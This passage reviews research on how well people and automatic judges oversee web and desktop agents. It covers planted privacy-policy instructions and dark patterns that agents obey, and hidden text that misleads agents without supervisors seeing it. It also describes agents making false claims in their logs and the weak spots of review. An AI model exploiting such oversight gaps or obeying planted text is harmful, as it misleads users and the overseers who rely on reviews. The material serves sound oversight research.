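Most of the text in these experiments was easy to read, so the results concern attention and judgement rather than eyesight. They can show how often people overlook legible text, but not how often they miss faint or tiny text, because nobody measured how contrast or size affected the results.

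### People facing the same pages as agents

In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), people and agents did the same tasks separately, so nobody supervised an agent. The team took 39 tasks from 19 real websites, such as looking up a flight booking, and made six altered versions of the page for each task, or 234 pages in total. Six agents working from screenshots attempted all 234, and 39 people attempted six each.

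One alteration was a privacy policy with a planted instruction. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy. The agents followed the instruction in 18% to 74% of cases, with Operator the lowest and an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest.

Those figures measure different things, since agreeing to a policy is different from obeying a sentence in it. The team's stricter measure for people also required them to enter sensitive information the task didn't require, and 90% did so. But a person who clicked "agree" without reading and then filled in too many boxes would also meet this measure. Chen and colleagues attribute the human result to inattention, trust and the habit of ignoring legal text, which seems right.

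| What the altered page led to | Six agents | 39 people |
|---|---|---|
| Following a planted instruction in a privacy policy (for people, accepting it and entering sensitive data) | 18–74% | 90% |
| Entering sensitive data in an irrelevant field | 8–77% | 74% |
| Entering sensitive data on a phishing page | 0–38% | 38% |
| Keeping a paid membership that was on by default | 74–100% | 77% or 36% |
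| Switching on a paid membership after emotional persuasion | 0–3% | 69% or 67% |
| Repeatedly clicking a link that froze the page | 0–18% | 10% |

Two rows list two human figures each because Chen and colleagues give one in their table and another in their text. The figures for emotional persuasion differ by only one person, but those for the default membership are 30 and 14, a large enough difference to change the conclusion. The team argues that people are warier of defaults than agents are. That holds if 14 people kept the membership, but if 30 did, people did slightly worse than Operator and only somewhat better than Claude.

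The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates are out of date. The human rates should age better.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that human oversight offers limited protection, but their experiment supports this only indirectly. A supervisor whose only task is to check might do so more carefully than a person trying to get a form filled in.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) also compared people and agents working separately, this time on live shopping, travel and media sites. They added nine types of dark patterns to the pages. The 29 participants avoided 67.5% of the added patterns, and the best of five agents, which ran on GPT-5, avoided 68.3%. In interviews afterwards, 25 of the 29 said they thought the designs were the websites' own. Some described closing pop-ups by reflex or clicking without reading.

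How well a person can check an agent depends on whether the two make different mistakes, not on whether their scores are similar. If an agent avoids 68.3% of the designs and a supervisor independently catches 67.5% of the rest, together they avoid about 90%. But people and agents in *SusBench* struggled with the same designs. When a page hid an extra fee behind a line of text that had to be clicked, people uncovered it 17.6% of the time and the GPT-5 agent 8.6%. Even if their mistakes on these pages were independent, the pair would find only about 25% of such fees.

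The agents' inputs may also have affected how often they avoided pop-up advertisements. Two agents worked from screenshots alone, and each avoided 65.5% of the pop-ups. Three others also received page elements from the HTML, with boxes drawn around them in the screenshot, and avoided 93% to 100%. Guo and colleagues found cases where the boxes marked a close button that was hard to see.

The screenshot-only agents did better with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons (84%, against 45% to 69%). On one page, the box around the button left out the small word "Advertisement" above it. People avoided 86% of the pop-ups and 60% of the disguised advertisements. No difference between people and an agent on any single type of design was statistically significant, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

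### Watching a recording of an agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the other eight. Participants did not know the study was about dark patterns. They could pause the video, let it play on to approve the agent's actions, or skip the rest if they disagreed.

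| Manipulation | People alone | People supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting on by default | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
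| Choice with an unexpected result | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Misleading claims about other customers | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |

The percentages are avoidance rates, each from about 11 people, so one person can move a figure by 8 to 10 points. Tang and colleagues report that people did better under supervision in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The count of 14 evidently includes the four ties, where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions. Average avoidance across all 16 tasks still rose from 72% to about 85%.

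Operator's own behavior probably explains part of this result. When the team ran it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a participant who let the videos of those 11 designs play to the end without paying attention would have scored 100% on them.

The other five tasks are a better test because Operator left the decision to the person. Average avoidance on these rose from 33% to 54%. Participants almost always examined an action when the agent asked them to confirm it, so the gain may come more from being asked at the right moment than from watching. Separating the two effects would require a third group that works alone but sees the same questions.

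People noticed manipulation less often while supervising. Asked after each task whether they had been aware of anything manipulative, participants said no 66% of the time when supervising and 59% when working alone. With 22 people doing eight tasks in each condition, the difference is small, about 12 answers out of 176, but it is in the opposite direction to the avoidance rates.

### Attentional tunnelling and the split screen

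Tang and colleagues attribute the lower awareness to attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates on one part of a scene and loses track of the rest. Four participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Two others checked only the tab the agent had opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. One participant said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the site and decided they might be too small.

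Tunnelling makes the perception gap worse because it draws the supervisor's attention to where the agent acts, and the reason for the action may be somewhere else. In the train example, the sentence claiming that the 9:10 is cancelled could be in ordinary black type at the foot of the page while the supervisor watches the agent click the 9:40 in the timetable.

The display adds to the problem. Participants saw Operator's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, a layout that many agents use. Eight of the 22 said they switched back and forth and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product but wasn't sure. Such guessing takes attention away from reading the page.

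*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a person approving each step also has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions, and that current interfaces do not help with this.

### Supervising a live agent

Participants in the Tang study were watching a video, so they could not take control. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent, Magentic-UI, as it worked. Magentic-UI displays a written log beside a live view of the browser. Participants could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. They ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might.

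The person and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza order, 5 of 10 at a list of tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 at working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. These counts leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the basket, and the participant read this and believed it, although the basket in the browser held only two. Both the log and the basket were legible on the same screen.

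In the most common error on the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three found the right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also describe a participant who saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

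Supervisors usually step in because of something visible. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a live web agent on 20 tasks each. People intervened when the agent clicked the wrong thing, kept repeating the same steps or ignored a price limit. They also stepped in when they realised they had a preference they hadn't mentioned, or when a page had a menu or captcha that the agent couldn't handle. One group of participants rarely intervened.

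The supervisor gets none of these cues when an agent books a sensible train because of a sentence only the agent noticed. The agent in this study also received the accessibility tree at every step, but the team did not examine whether the tree ever led it to do something its supervisor couldn't explain.

### Eye tracking

Eye tracking might show whether supervisors fail because they look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people wear glasses that recorded their gaze while they oversaw a coding agent writing six short programs. Two programs were correct, two had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and two had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants were told at the start that the checks covered only basic functions.

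Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants' eye movements were a poor predictor of which defects they would catch. Across all participants, successful tasks had 147 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) a minute, and unsuccessful tasks had 167. But among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the successful task had about seven more fixations a minute than the unsuccessful one. These rates don't measure whether participants looked at the faulty line.

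The time participants spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of that time not typing, presumably reading or thinking. But finding a defect itself takes time, so a slow review is not necessarily careful.

Looking at the evidence was not always enough, either. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some participants misinterpreted evidence of the defect that was in front of them, while others ran only generic checks that could not have exposed it. Recognizing a faulty line of code takes more reasoning than recognizing a ticked box in a screenshot. Still, eye-tracking data showing that a supervisor looked at a sentence would not establish that they understood how it would affect the agent.

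### Stopping an agent without finding the cause

Much of the improvement that Tang and colleagues measured came from participants who skipped the rest of a recording when the agent did something unexpected. Some skipped because the agent had not scrolled to the end of the terms and conditions. These participants avoided the manipulation without necessarily recognising it.

A supervisor who stops a payment because the agent seems careless has arguably done their job, since they have prevented the loss whether or not they can identify the trick. Stopping an agent is also justified when it accepts terms it hasn't read.

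A supervisor who stops an agent without knowing why it erred doesn't know what to change. They may restart the task on the same page, where the same text can mislead the agent again. Because supervisors can halt a run without knowing the cause of the error, a log entry recording the halt is not evidence that they saw the text that misled the agent.

This experiment also could not measure needless stops, because all 16 websites contained a manipulation. A participant who skipped nearly everything would have scored very well. Frequent stopping can leave many tasks unfinished. Operator was the hardest agent to fool in most of the tests by Chen and colleagues, mainly because it halted or asked for confirmation whenever it encountered sensitive information, but it completed only 26% to 51% of its tasks.

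A fairer test would mix manipulated and harmless pages and ask participants who stopped the agent what they thought had gone wrong. Researchers could then report how often people stopped a manipulated agent, how often they identified the cause, and how often they stopped an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

### Whether real supervisors would do better

Participants in the dark-pattern studies were not trained reviewers, and many had little at stake. Chen and colleagues paid theirs $3 to act as people with invented identities and credit scores, but told them to avoid privacy violations. Tang and colleagues also supplied fictional details. People may well be more careful with their own money, and one of Tang's participants did not want an agent's help with shopping for that reason.

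Other features of the experiments probably made people look better at supervising than they would be in practice. Participants in a one-hour study are there to watch the screen, yet eight of the 12 people who supervised Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running and do something else. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring in real time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners tend to become less involved as they gain confidence in an agent. In that study's survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests. Given how confident people were about the defects they missed, that figure may reflect their intentions more than their behavior.

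Skill at the task seems to help. In the eye-tracking study, six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, while seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Someone supervising purchases or bookings may therefore benefit more from knowing the business than from knowing the agent.

Feedback may help too. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They fixed 28% of silent defects before that and 51% afterward, although practice could explain some of the rise. A visible failure had a briefer effect. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but if it holds up, supervisors may lose their extra alertness after a single trouble-free task.

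## Studies of judging recorded runs from screenshots

Someone reviewing a finished run has more time than someone supervising live, and can go back to an earlier screenshot or compare the result with the request. Researchers use such reviews to measure how good agents are and to choose training examples for them, so a reviewer's mistake can affect much more than one run.

### How people and models grade a run

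The basic question is whether the agent did what the user asked. For some tasks, a script can check this by looking up a database record or reading a file. But someone has to write a script for each task, a website redesign can break the script, and many tasks have several acceptable results.

Human judgement is the usual alternative. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), at least two annotators read the task, actions and screenshots of each run and marked it a success or a failure, and a third resolved any conflict. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two to four graduate students judged each of 931 phone-agent runs. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and the students discussed the disputed runs until they agreed on a label.

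Human review is slow and expensive, so researchers also use automatic judges, which are models that read a recorded run and decide whether the agent succeeded or misbehaved. WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, lists the task's key requirements, picks out the screenshots relevant to them, and gives a verdict based on those screenshots and the list of actions. It does not use the agent's closing message, which may contain false claims. Its verdicts matched human verdicts about 85% of the time.

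A judge's precision is the share of the runs it passed that people also passed, and its recall is the share of the runs people passed that it also passed. Lenient judges tend to have high recall and low precision, and strict judges the opposite.

Both measures treat the human label as the truth. This is reasonable for judging whether a user would be satisfied, but less so for explaining why the agent acted as it did, because the annotators have only the recorded material. Two annotators can agree completely about the same screenshots and both be wrong, and a judge that found evidence missing from those screenshots would score lower for disagreeing with them.

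This may be one reason why extra input did so little for the phone-agent judges. Adding the list of on-screen elements to the screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but the labels came from people who worked mainly from the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) is more careful than most about its labels. Because only one person diagnosed each failure, it treats the diagnoses as a reference for checking a judge, not as definitive truth.

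### AgentRewardBench

AgentRewardBench, published in 2025, was the first benchmark for automatic judges of web agents. Experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five sets of web tasks, and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. It also reports that no automatic judge had a precision above 70%, which means that the experts had marked as failures at least 30% of the runs each judge passed.

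Judges have since become more precise. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of the runs and found that those based on large language models had a precision of 77% to 89%. Their recall was only 35% to 65%, so they rejected at least a third of the runs that people had passed. These judges received the final page's accessibility tree but no screenshots, which may have made them stricter.

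The same judges still had trouble detecting side effects. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 27% to 34% for side effects, compared with 84% to 90% for noticing that an agent was repeating itself. Only 19 of the runs had a side effect, so the side-effect scores are rough estimates.

### The Universal Verifier study

Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier, an automatic judge that writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It grades the criteria twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots, because a difference between the two grades can expose a claim the agent made up. After a separate check for unrequested side effects, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. One run with 47 screenshots took 65 calls to a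 model.

The team compared the verifier with people on 106 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. The company Browserbase supplied the annotators, normally two per run. They first practised on ten runs with known answers. In the blind stage, they saw the task, the run and the verifier's criteria, but none of its scores. They then saw its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed.

Annotators changed 34 (16.6%) of their outcome judgements. Of these, 31 changed from success to failure and two changed to success, all in agreement with the verifier. The remaining one moved away from the verifier's verdict. The table uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

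| | Blind | After seeing the verifier's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on which people and the verifier agreed | 79% | 91% |
| Kappa between people and the verifier | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Share of runs passed by people that the verifier failed | 62% | 35% |
| Share of runs failed by people that the verifier passed | 5% | 4% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

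These rates imply that the annotators' combined verdict was a pass for 29 of the 106 runs when they judged blind, and that the verifier marked 18 of those 29 as failures. Afterwards, the combined verdict was a pass for 17 runs, and the verifier marked 6 of those as failures.

Agreement between annotators rose slightly, but their kappa fell because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. When annotators mark most runs as failed, two of them will agree more often by chance. The chance agreement implied by the figures rose from about 53% to 63%.

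Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For the Browserbase runs, they base this on a kappa of 0.58 between the verifier and labels that people gave after seeing its reasoning. With the blind labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators. They also report a kappa of 0.64 on 140 runs labelled by their own experts, but they had used those runs to develop the verifier.

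### Missed evidence, anchoring or different standards

The 31 changes seem to have happened because the verifier drew people's attention to evidence they had overlooked in the screenshots. One annotator's account supports this. The agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, and the annotator trusted the result, but the filtered list showed a cheaper car.

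The same annotator's other examples are less clear, because they depend partly on how closely the reviewer looked and partly on how much proof a reviewer should demand. In one, the agent found a set of neighbourhood maps but never gave the user the list. In another, it described UPS pickup-point services that no screenshot showed, and the annotator had accepted the description because it sounded like normal UPS service. In a third, the agent set a "weekly" filter on one house-cleaning site and then recommended a cleaner from a different source.

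Anchoring is another possible explanation. People who see a confident verdict tend to move towards it, and 33 of the 34 changes were towards the verifier's verdict. But the annotators' combined verdicts still passed six runs that the verifier had failed, so they didn't simply defer to it. Because every annotator saw the verifier's real verdict, the study can't show whether they were correcting mistakes or just being persuaded. A better design would have some annotators review the run again without seeing a verdict, and show others a deliberately wrong one.

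Annotators also apply different standards. If the verifier had only been pointing out plain facts, the two annotators on each run should have agreed much more afterwards, but their disagreements about the outcome fell only from 21 or 22 (the paper gives both) to 18. They agreed even less on whether the agent had worked sensibly (blind kappa 0.45), which is the judgement that an unseen cause is most likely to distort.

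Rosset and colleagues also re-checked part of AgentRewardBench. An expert reviewed 30 runs that the agent had finished within its step limit and the original annotators had marked as successful, and judged 8 of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The annotator may have missed this visible detail or interpreted the task generously.

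The result suggests that 27% of such passes are wrong, but with only 30 runs the true figure could plausibly be from about 14% to 44%. One person did the re-check using the team's own guidelines and looked only at passes, so it could not find runs that people had wrongly failed. If people had wrongly passed 27% of the runs they passed and made no other mistakes, a perfect judge would score 100% for precision but only 73% for recall. Some of the newer judges' apparent strictness may therefore reflect people's lenient labelling, but probably not all of it, since the best of these judges had a recall of 65%, which is still below 73%.

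Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide better evidence that people miss errors, because no judge influenced their participants and the right answers were known. They asked 12 people to check finished runs using three kinds of summary. The participants correctly assessed 33 of 36 right answers but only 36 of 69 wrong ones. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and some did not open all the screenshots. The summaries sometimes included false claims from the agent's log, which made the errors harder to find, but participants always had access to the full record.

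The type of summary seemed to matter. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed. In a further experiment with 12 people, a new interface based on the checklist helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When people using the new interface missed an error, they were more confident than people using the standard display.

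So people do overlook visible evidence in recorded runs, and this probably accounts for some of the 31 changes, though how many is unknown. The verifier and the annotators worked from the same recordings, so the study shows little about causes that the recordings left out.

### Runs of more than a hundred steps

Runs are getting longer, and the evidence of a failure may be in one screenshot out of hundreds. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs with a median of 121 steps, using 166 hours of recordings in 112 desktop applications.

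Most of the benchmark's labels come from how recordings were paired with instructions rather than from opinion. Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then carried out both themselves. Pairing a recording with the other instruction produces a failure that still looks like competent, finished work. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it correctly. The benchmark has 850 of these failures and 523 successes.

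The successes were harder to confirm. The team excluded 327 of 850 recordings of people doing what they had set out to do, because reviewers had concerns that nobody could resolve. Long runs are evidently difficult for people to judge, even when the person who made the recording also wrote the instruction.

The table shows the three best judges among those that could choose which files and screenshots to open. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

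| Judge | Balanced accuracy, 528 hard items | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy, 683 easier items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 94.6% |

GPT-5.5 opened about 12 images per run on average, a tenth of what a typical run contains. Judges that received every screenshot at once got smaller copies, at 512×332 pixels. If the original was 1920 pixels wide, a 12-pixel capital letter would shrink to about 3 pixels, at or below the smallest size that models could read in the tests by Vohra and Xu. An automatic judge, like a human reviewer, can therefore miss text that the agent read at full size.

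Screenshots still mattered. In a separate test, a judge given the instruction and the list of actions but no images scored 57.7%, and one given the instruction and only the final screenshot scored 49.1%, no better than guessing.

The judges again had trouble with side effects. In one run, the person posted an update to an all-staff channel, which was not part of the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected and correctly labelled only 24.1% of runs with bad side effects, and no other judge did better than 12.1%. Since GPT-5.5 rejected most failures overall, it must have rejected many of these runs but labelled them as the wrong type of failure.

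Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agree, and they report no scores for people judging the same items. Their results therefore can't show whether a human reviewer would beat 80.9%. All the failures are near misses by competent people, so they include none of the loops and crashes that real agents produce.

### Clearing, blaming and misdiagnosing

A perception gap can lead a reviewer into three different errors, and they have different consequences.

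A reviewer may approve a bad action because they did not see what caused it. For example, if an agent reads a false notice that the 9:10 train is cancelled and books the 9:40, the record shows an ordinary booking. None of these studies can show how often this happens, because their labels come either from people or models who worked from the recorded run, or from instructions that differ in visible ways.

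The reviewer may also blame the agent for an action that its input explains. Suppose the user asked for the earliest train, and that train really was cancelled. The page text that the agent received included the cancellation notice, but the screenshot shows only the part of the page above it. To the reviewer, the agent seems to have ignored an available train, so the reviewer marks a correct decision as a failure. A reviewer makes the same error by zooming in on the saved file, finding a condition in fine print, and faulting the agent for disregarding words that were illegible in the smaller image it received.

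The third error is to find the fault but name the wrong cause. For example, hidden text may lead an agent to add travel insurance at checkout. A reviewer may reject the insurance but record that the agent was careless with the checkout options. The developer may then train the agent to handle checkout pages better, but hidden text could still mislead it elsewhere.

Studies of failure diagnosis suggest that the cause of a failure is hard to locate even when the record is fairly complete. For *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers worked backwards from the visible failure to the earliest step that caused it, using the screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions. They could also see a model's suggested diagnosis, which again could have anchored their judgments. If the failure originated in an input that nobody saved, reviewers using this method will stop at the first visible mistake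 after it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that the step a person picks as decisive often comes after the wrong belief entered the agent's plan or notes. In 72% of the failed runs it examined, something earlier in the record contradicted the error, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked both the step that caused a failure and the first step where the failure became visible. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89% to 99% of runs, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88, but these figures don't measure whether they agreed on the steps they marked.

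### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 steps, and 40 of them are bad. The cause is visible in the screenshot for 20 of the bad steps and not visible for the other 20. A reviewer rejects 18 of the first group and 1 of the second, and approves every other step.

| Type of step | Before review | Caught | Approved | Share of approved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
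| Good | 960 | 0 | 960 | 97.9% |
| Bad, visible cause | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Bad, unseen cause | 20 | 1 | 19 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,000 | 19 | 981 | 100% |

The review cuts the share of bad steps from 4% to 2.1%, but almost all of the improvement is in bad steps with a visible cause, which fall from 2% of all steps to 0.2%. Those with an unseen cause fall only from 2% to 1.9%, and they make up 19 of the 21 bad steps that remain.

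A more careful reviewer would not help much, because catching all 20 visible cases would still leave 19 bad steps among 979, or 1.9%. The reviewer would need different evidence to catch those 19.

A second reviewer could make the labels look more trustworthy than they are. If two reviewers independently catch 90% of the bad steps with visible causes and 5% of the other bad steps, they will agree on about 99.5% of all steps, with a kappa of about 0.85. That would count as excellent agreement in any of the studies above, even though each reviewer would miss more than half of the bad steps.

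An approval from such a reviewer is good evidence that the step contains no visible mistake, but little evidence that the agent acted for a sound reason or that nothing outside the screenshot influenced it. The reliability of a real approval depends on how many bad steps have causes the screenshot doesn't show, which nobody has measured.

### When the labels train or score agents

Many developers now use verdicts on recorded runs to select training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a run becomes a training example only if an automatic judge marks it successful. The judge receives the actions, the agent's reasoning, the final accessibility tree, and only the first and last screenshots. An agent that was misled halfway through can pass if the last page looks right, and the next agent is then trained on that run.

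In the invented example, the approved steps used for training would include 19 in which the agent acted on something it should have ignored. Training can also discourage good behaviour if reviewers blame agents for decisions that were justified by input the reviewers didn't see. An agent penalised for skipping a cancelled train may learn to ignore cancellation notices.

Some methods use the judge's verdict as a reward, so the agent learns to do whatever the judge approves. Wang and colleagues found that judges that scored higher on their benchmark also produced better agents when used this way. But the benchmark measures agreement with people who reviewed recorded runs, so a judge can score well and still miss the same things they did. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a method that accepts a run only if repeated queries to a judge all return a pass. This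 reduces wrong passes caused by chance, but it can't supply evidence missing from the screenshots.

Missed errors also distort agents' scores. Suppose two agents each make 20 bad steps in 1,000, one always for visible reasons and the other always for unseen ones. The same reviewer would catch 18 of the first agent's errors and 1 of the second's, and report error rates of 1.8% and 0.1%. A company choosing between them on these rates would pick the second agent, even though both make the same number of errors.

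Published success rates depend heavily on the choice of judge. Rosset and colleagues re-scored runs from WebVoyager, a widely used set of web tasks. WebVoyager's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6% and an agent running on GPT-5 90.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 37.9% and 71.0%.

Giving the judge more than screenshots seems to help. In *WebRetriever* (2026), a judge that also used the requests a page sent to its server agreed with people 97.0% of the time, versus 87.2% for the best earlier method, although it also ran on a different model. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), judges that could inspect the environment scored 0.13 higher on F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, than judges that only read the run. Both studies measured how well judges could tell whether the task succeeded. To judge why an agent took a step, a reviewer also needs the input the agent had at that moment, which the live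 page may no longer show.

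## Tests of rendering and logging practices

An application can save most of an agent's input during a run, but nobody can reliably reconstruct that input afterwards. Researchers have tested several ways to save, display, filter and check it. Most tests measured whether agents or automatic judges became more accurate, and hardly any involved human reviewers. No single practice addresses all four sources of the perception gap.

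### Saving the image the model received

Saving the exact file that the application sends removes most of the difference between the saved screenshot and the model input image, but the service may still shrink the image on arrival. An application can prevent this by capping the screenshot's size before sending it.

After discovering that the service was silently shrinking the competition agent's screenshots, Han tried capping them at 1440×810 pixels before sending them, then scaling the model's coordinates back up to the size of the browser window. In a calibration test, the coordinates for a 1920×1080 screenshot had needed correcting by a factor of 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically. For a 1440×810 screenshot, the factors were 1.010 and 0.993, so the service had evidently not shrunk that image.

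On a real page, the old agent missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and the new one came within 5 pixels of each. On 24 development tasks, the number solved rose from 8 to 20, and the share that ran out of steps fell from 67% to 4%. The new agent included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the cap, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent looping.

The experiment tested clicking, but capping the screenshot's size also gives the reviewer a file with the same pixels as the model's input. Capping loses little detail, since the service would have shrunk the image anyway. The right cap differs between models, so developers have to recalibrate it when they switch models.

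The file format of saved screenshots also matters. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, studied phone agents that rely on a separate model to read the screen. They wanted to know which screens in one run exactly matched screenshots they had used for training, but the run had stored only JPEGs, which lose pixel detail that PNGs would have kept. Matching from the JPEGs gave the wrong answer for 32 of 6,304 screens, which failed an accuracy check the team had set in advance.

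PNGs take more space. The median run in the long-run benchmark by Lù and colleagues has 121 steps, which would take about 60 megabytes if each PNG is half a megabyte. A log needs to store each screenshot only once, even if the model receives it again at later steps, and record which ones the model received at each step.

### Full resolution, zoom and contrast enhancement

Zoom and contrast enhancement help with content that is in the pixels but too small or too faint for the eye. The simplest enhancement stretches a narrow range of pixel values over the full range:

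new value = 255 × (old value − low) / (high − low)

Suppose a page has grey 250 letters on white, a contrast ratio of about 1.04:1. A contrast stretch with low set to 245 and high to 255 turns the letters grey 128 and raises the ratio to about 4:1. Everything darker than 245 turns solid black, so the reviewer has to switch between the enhanced picture and the original. The stretch also multiplies compression errors by 25, which is another reason to avoid JPEG. A dark page needs a range at the dark end of the scale.

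Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, reports that Tesseract, a widely used text-recognition program, can read letters of grey 254 on white (255). This one-level difference is below the average contrast threshold of people with normal sight.

The studies described here did not test whether these tools help reviewers catch more errors, and the improved interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried did not make people meaningfully more accurate. Zoom helps only reviewers who already suspect a particular part of the page, so they can still miss text they don't think to look at.

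### A list of the text in the picture

Software can read each saved screenshot, list every piece of text with its position, and flag text that is small or faint. The list includes both text that is hard to see and text that nobody looks at, and a reviewer who will not study every corner of a screenshot might still skim it.

Automatic judges seem to benefit from a written record of the screenshots. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents' answers rest on what appeared on their screens. Its judge first transcribes every screenshot and describes icons, badges and photos, then checks the agent's claims against those notes alone. The paper compared this method with three ways of giving the judge the screenshots themselves, using the same model and the same runs. The table shows how often each method's verdicts matched people's.

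| What the judge received | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes extracted from each screenshot | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All the screenshots, shrunk | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, with recognised text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Nam and colleagues think that shrinking the screenshots loses fine detail, while viewing a few at a time makes it harder to follow the whole run. The result does not show that human reviewers would benefit. It also does not show that the notes contained anything people had missed, because the reference verdicts came from people who had reviewed the same runs.

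Extraction can lose evidence too. In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture for its round top and slim legs, both clear in the product photo. The notes left out those details, so all three judges the team tried did not credit an answer that the human annotator had accepted. A reviewer therefore needs the picture as well as what was extracted from it.

Reader models also miss a lot of ordinary text. Xu and Wang used a simulated phone platform, where they could generate the correct list of elements for every screen. Their reader, the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B, got 25.6% of the elements wrong on half-size screenshots, mostly by leaving them out. About 17% of the items it listed matched nothing on the screen.

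When the reader misread an element during one task, it misread the same element during another task 73.2% of the time, compared with an expected 30.9% if its errors had been independent. A larger model from the same family repeated 77.7% of its own errors. Running the same reader twice is therefore a poor way to catch misreadings. These figures compare each reader only with itself, so they do not show whether different models misread the same elements.

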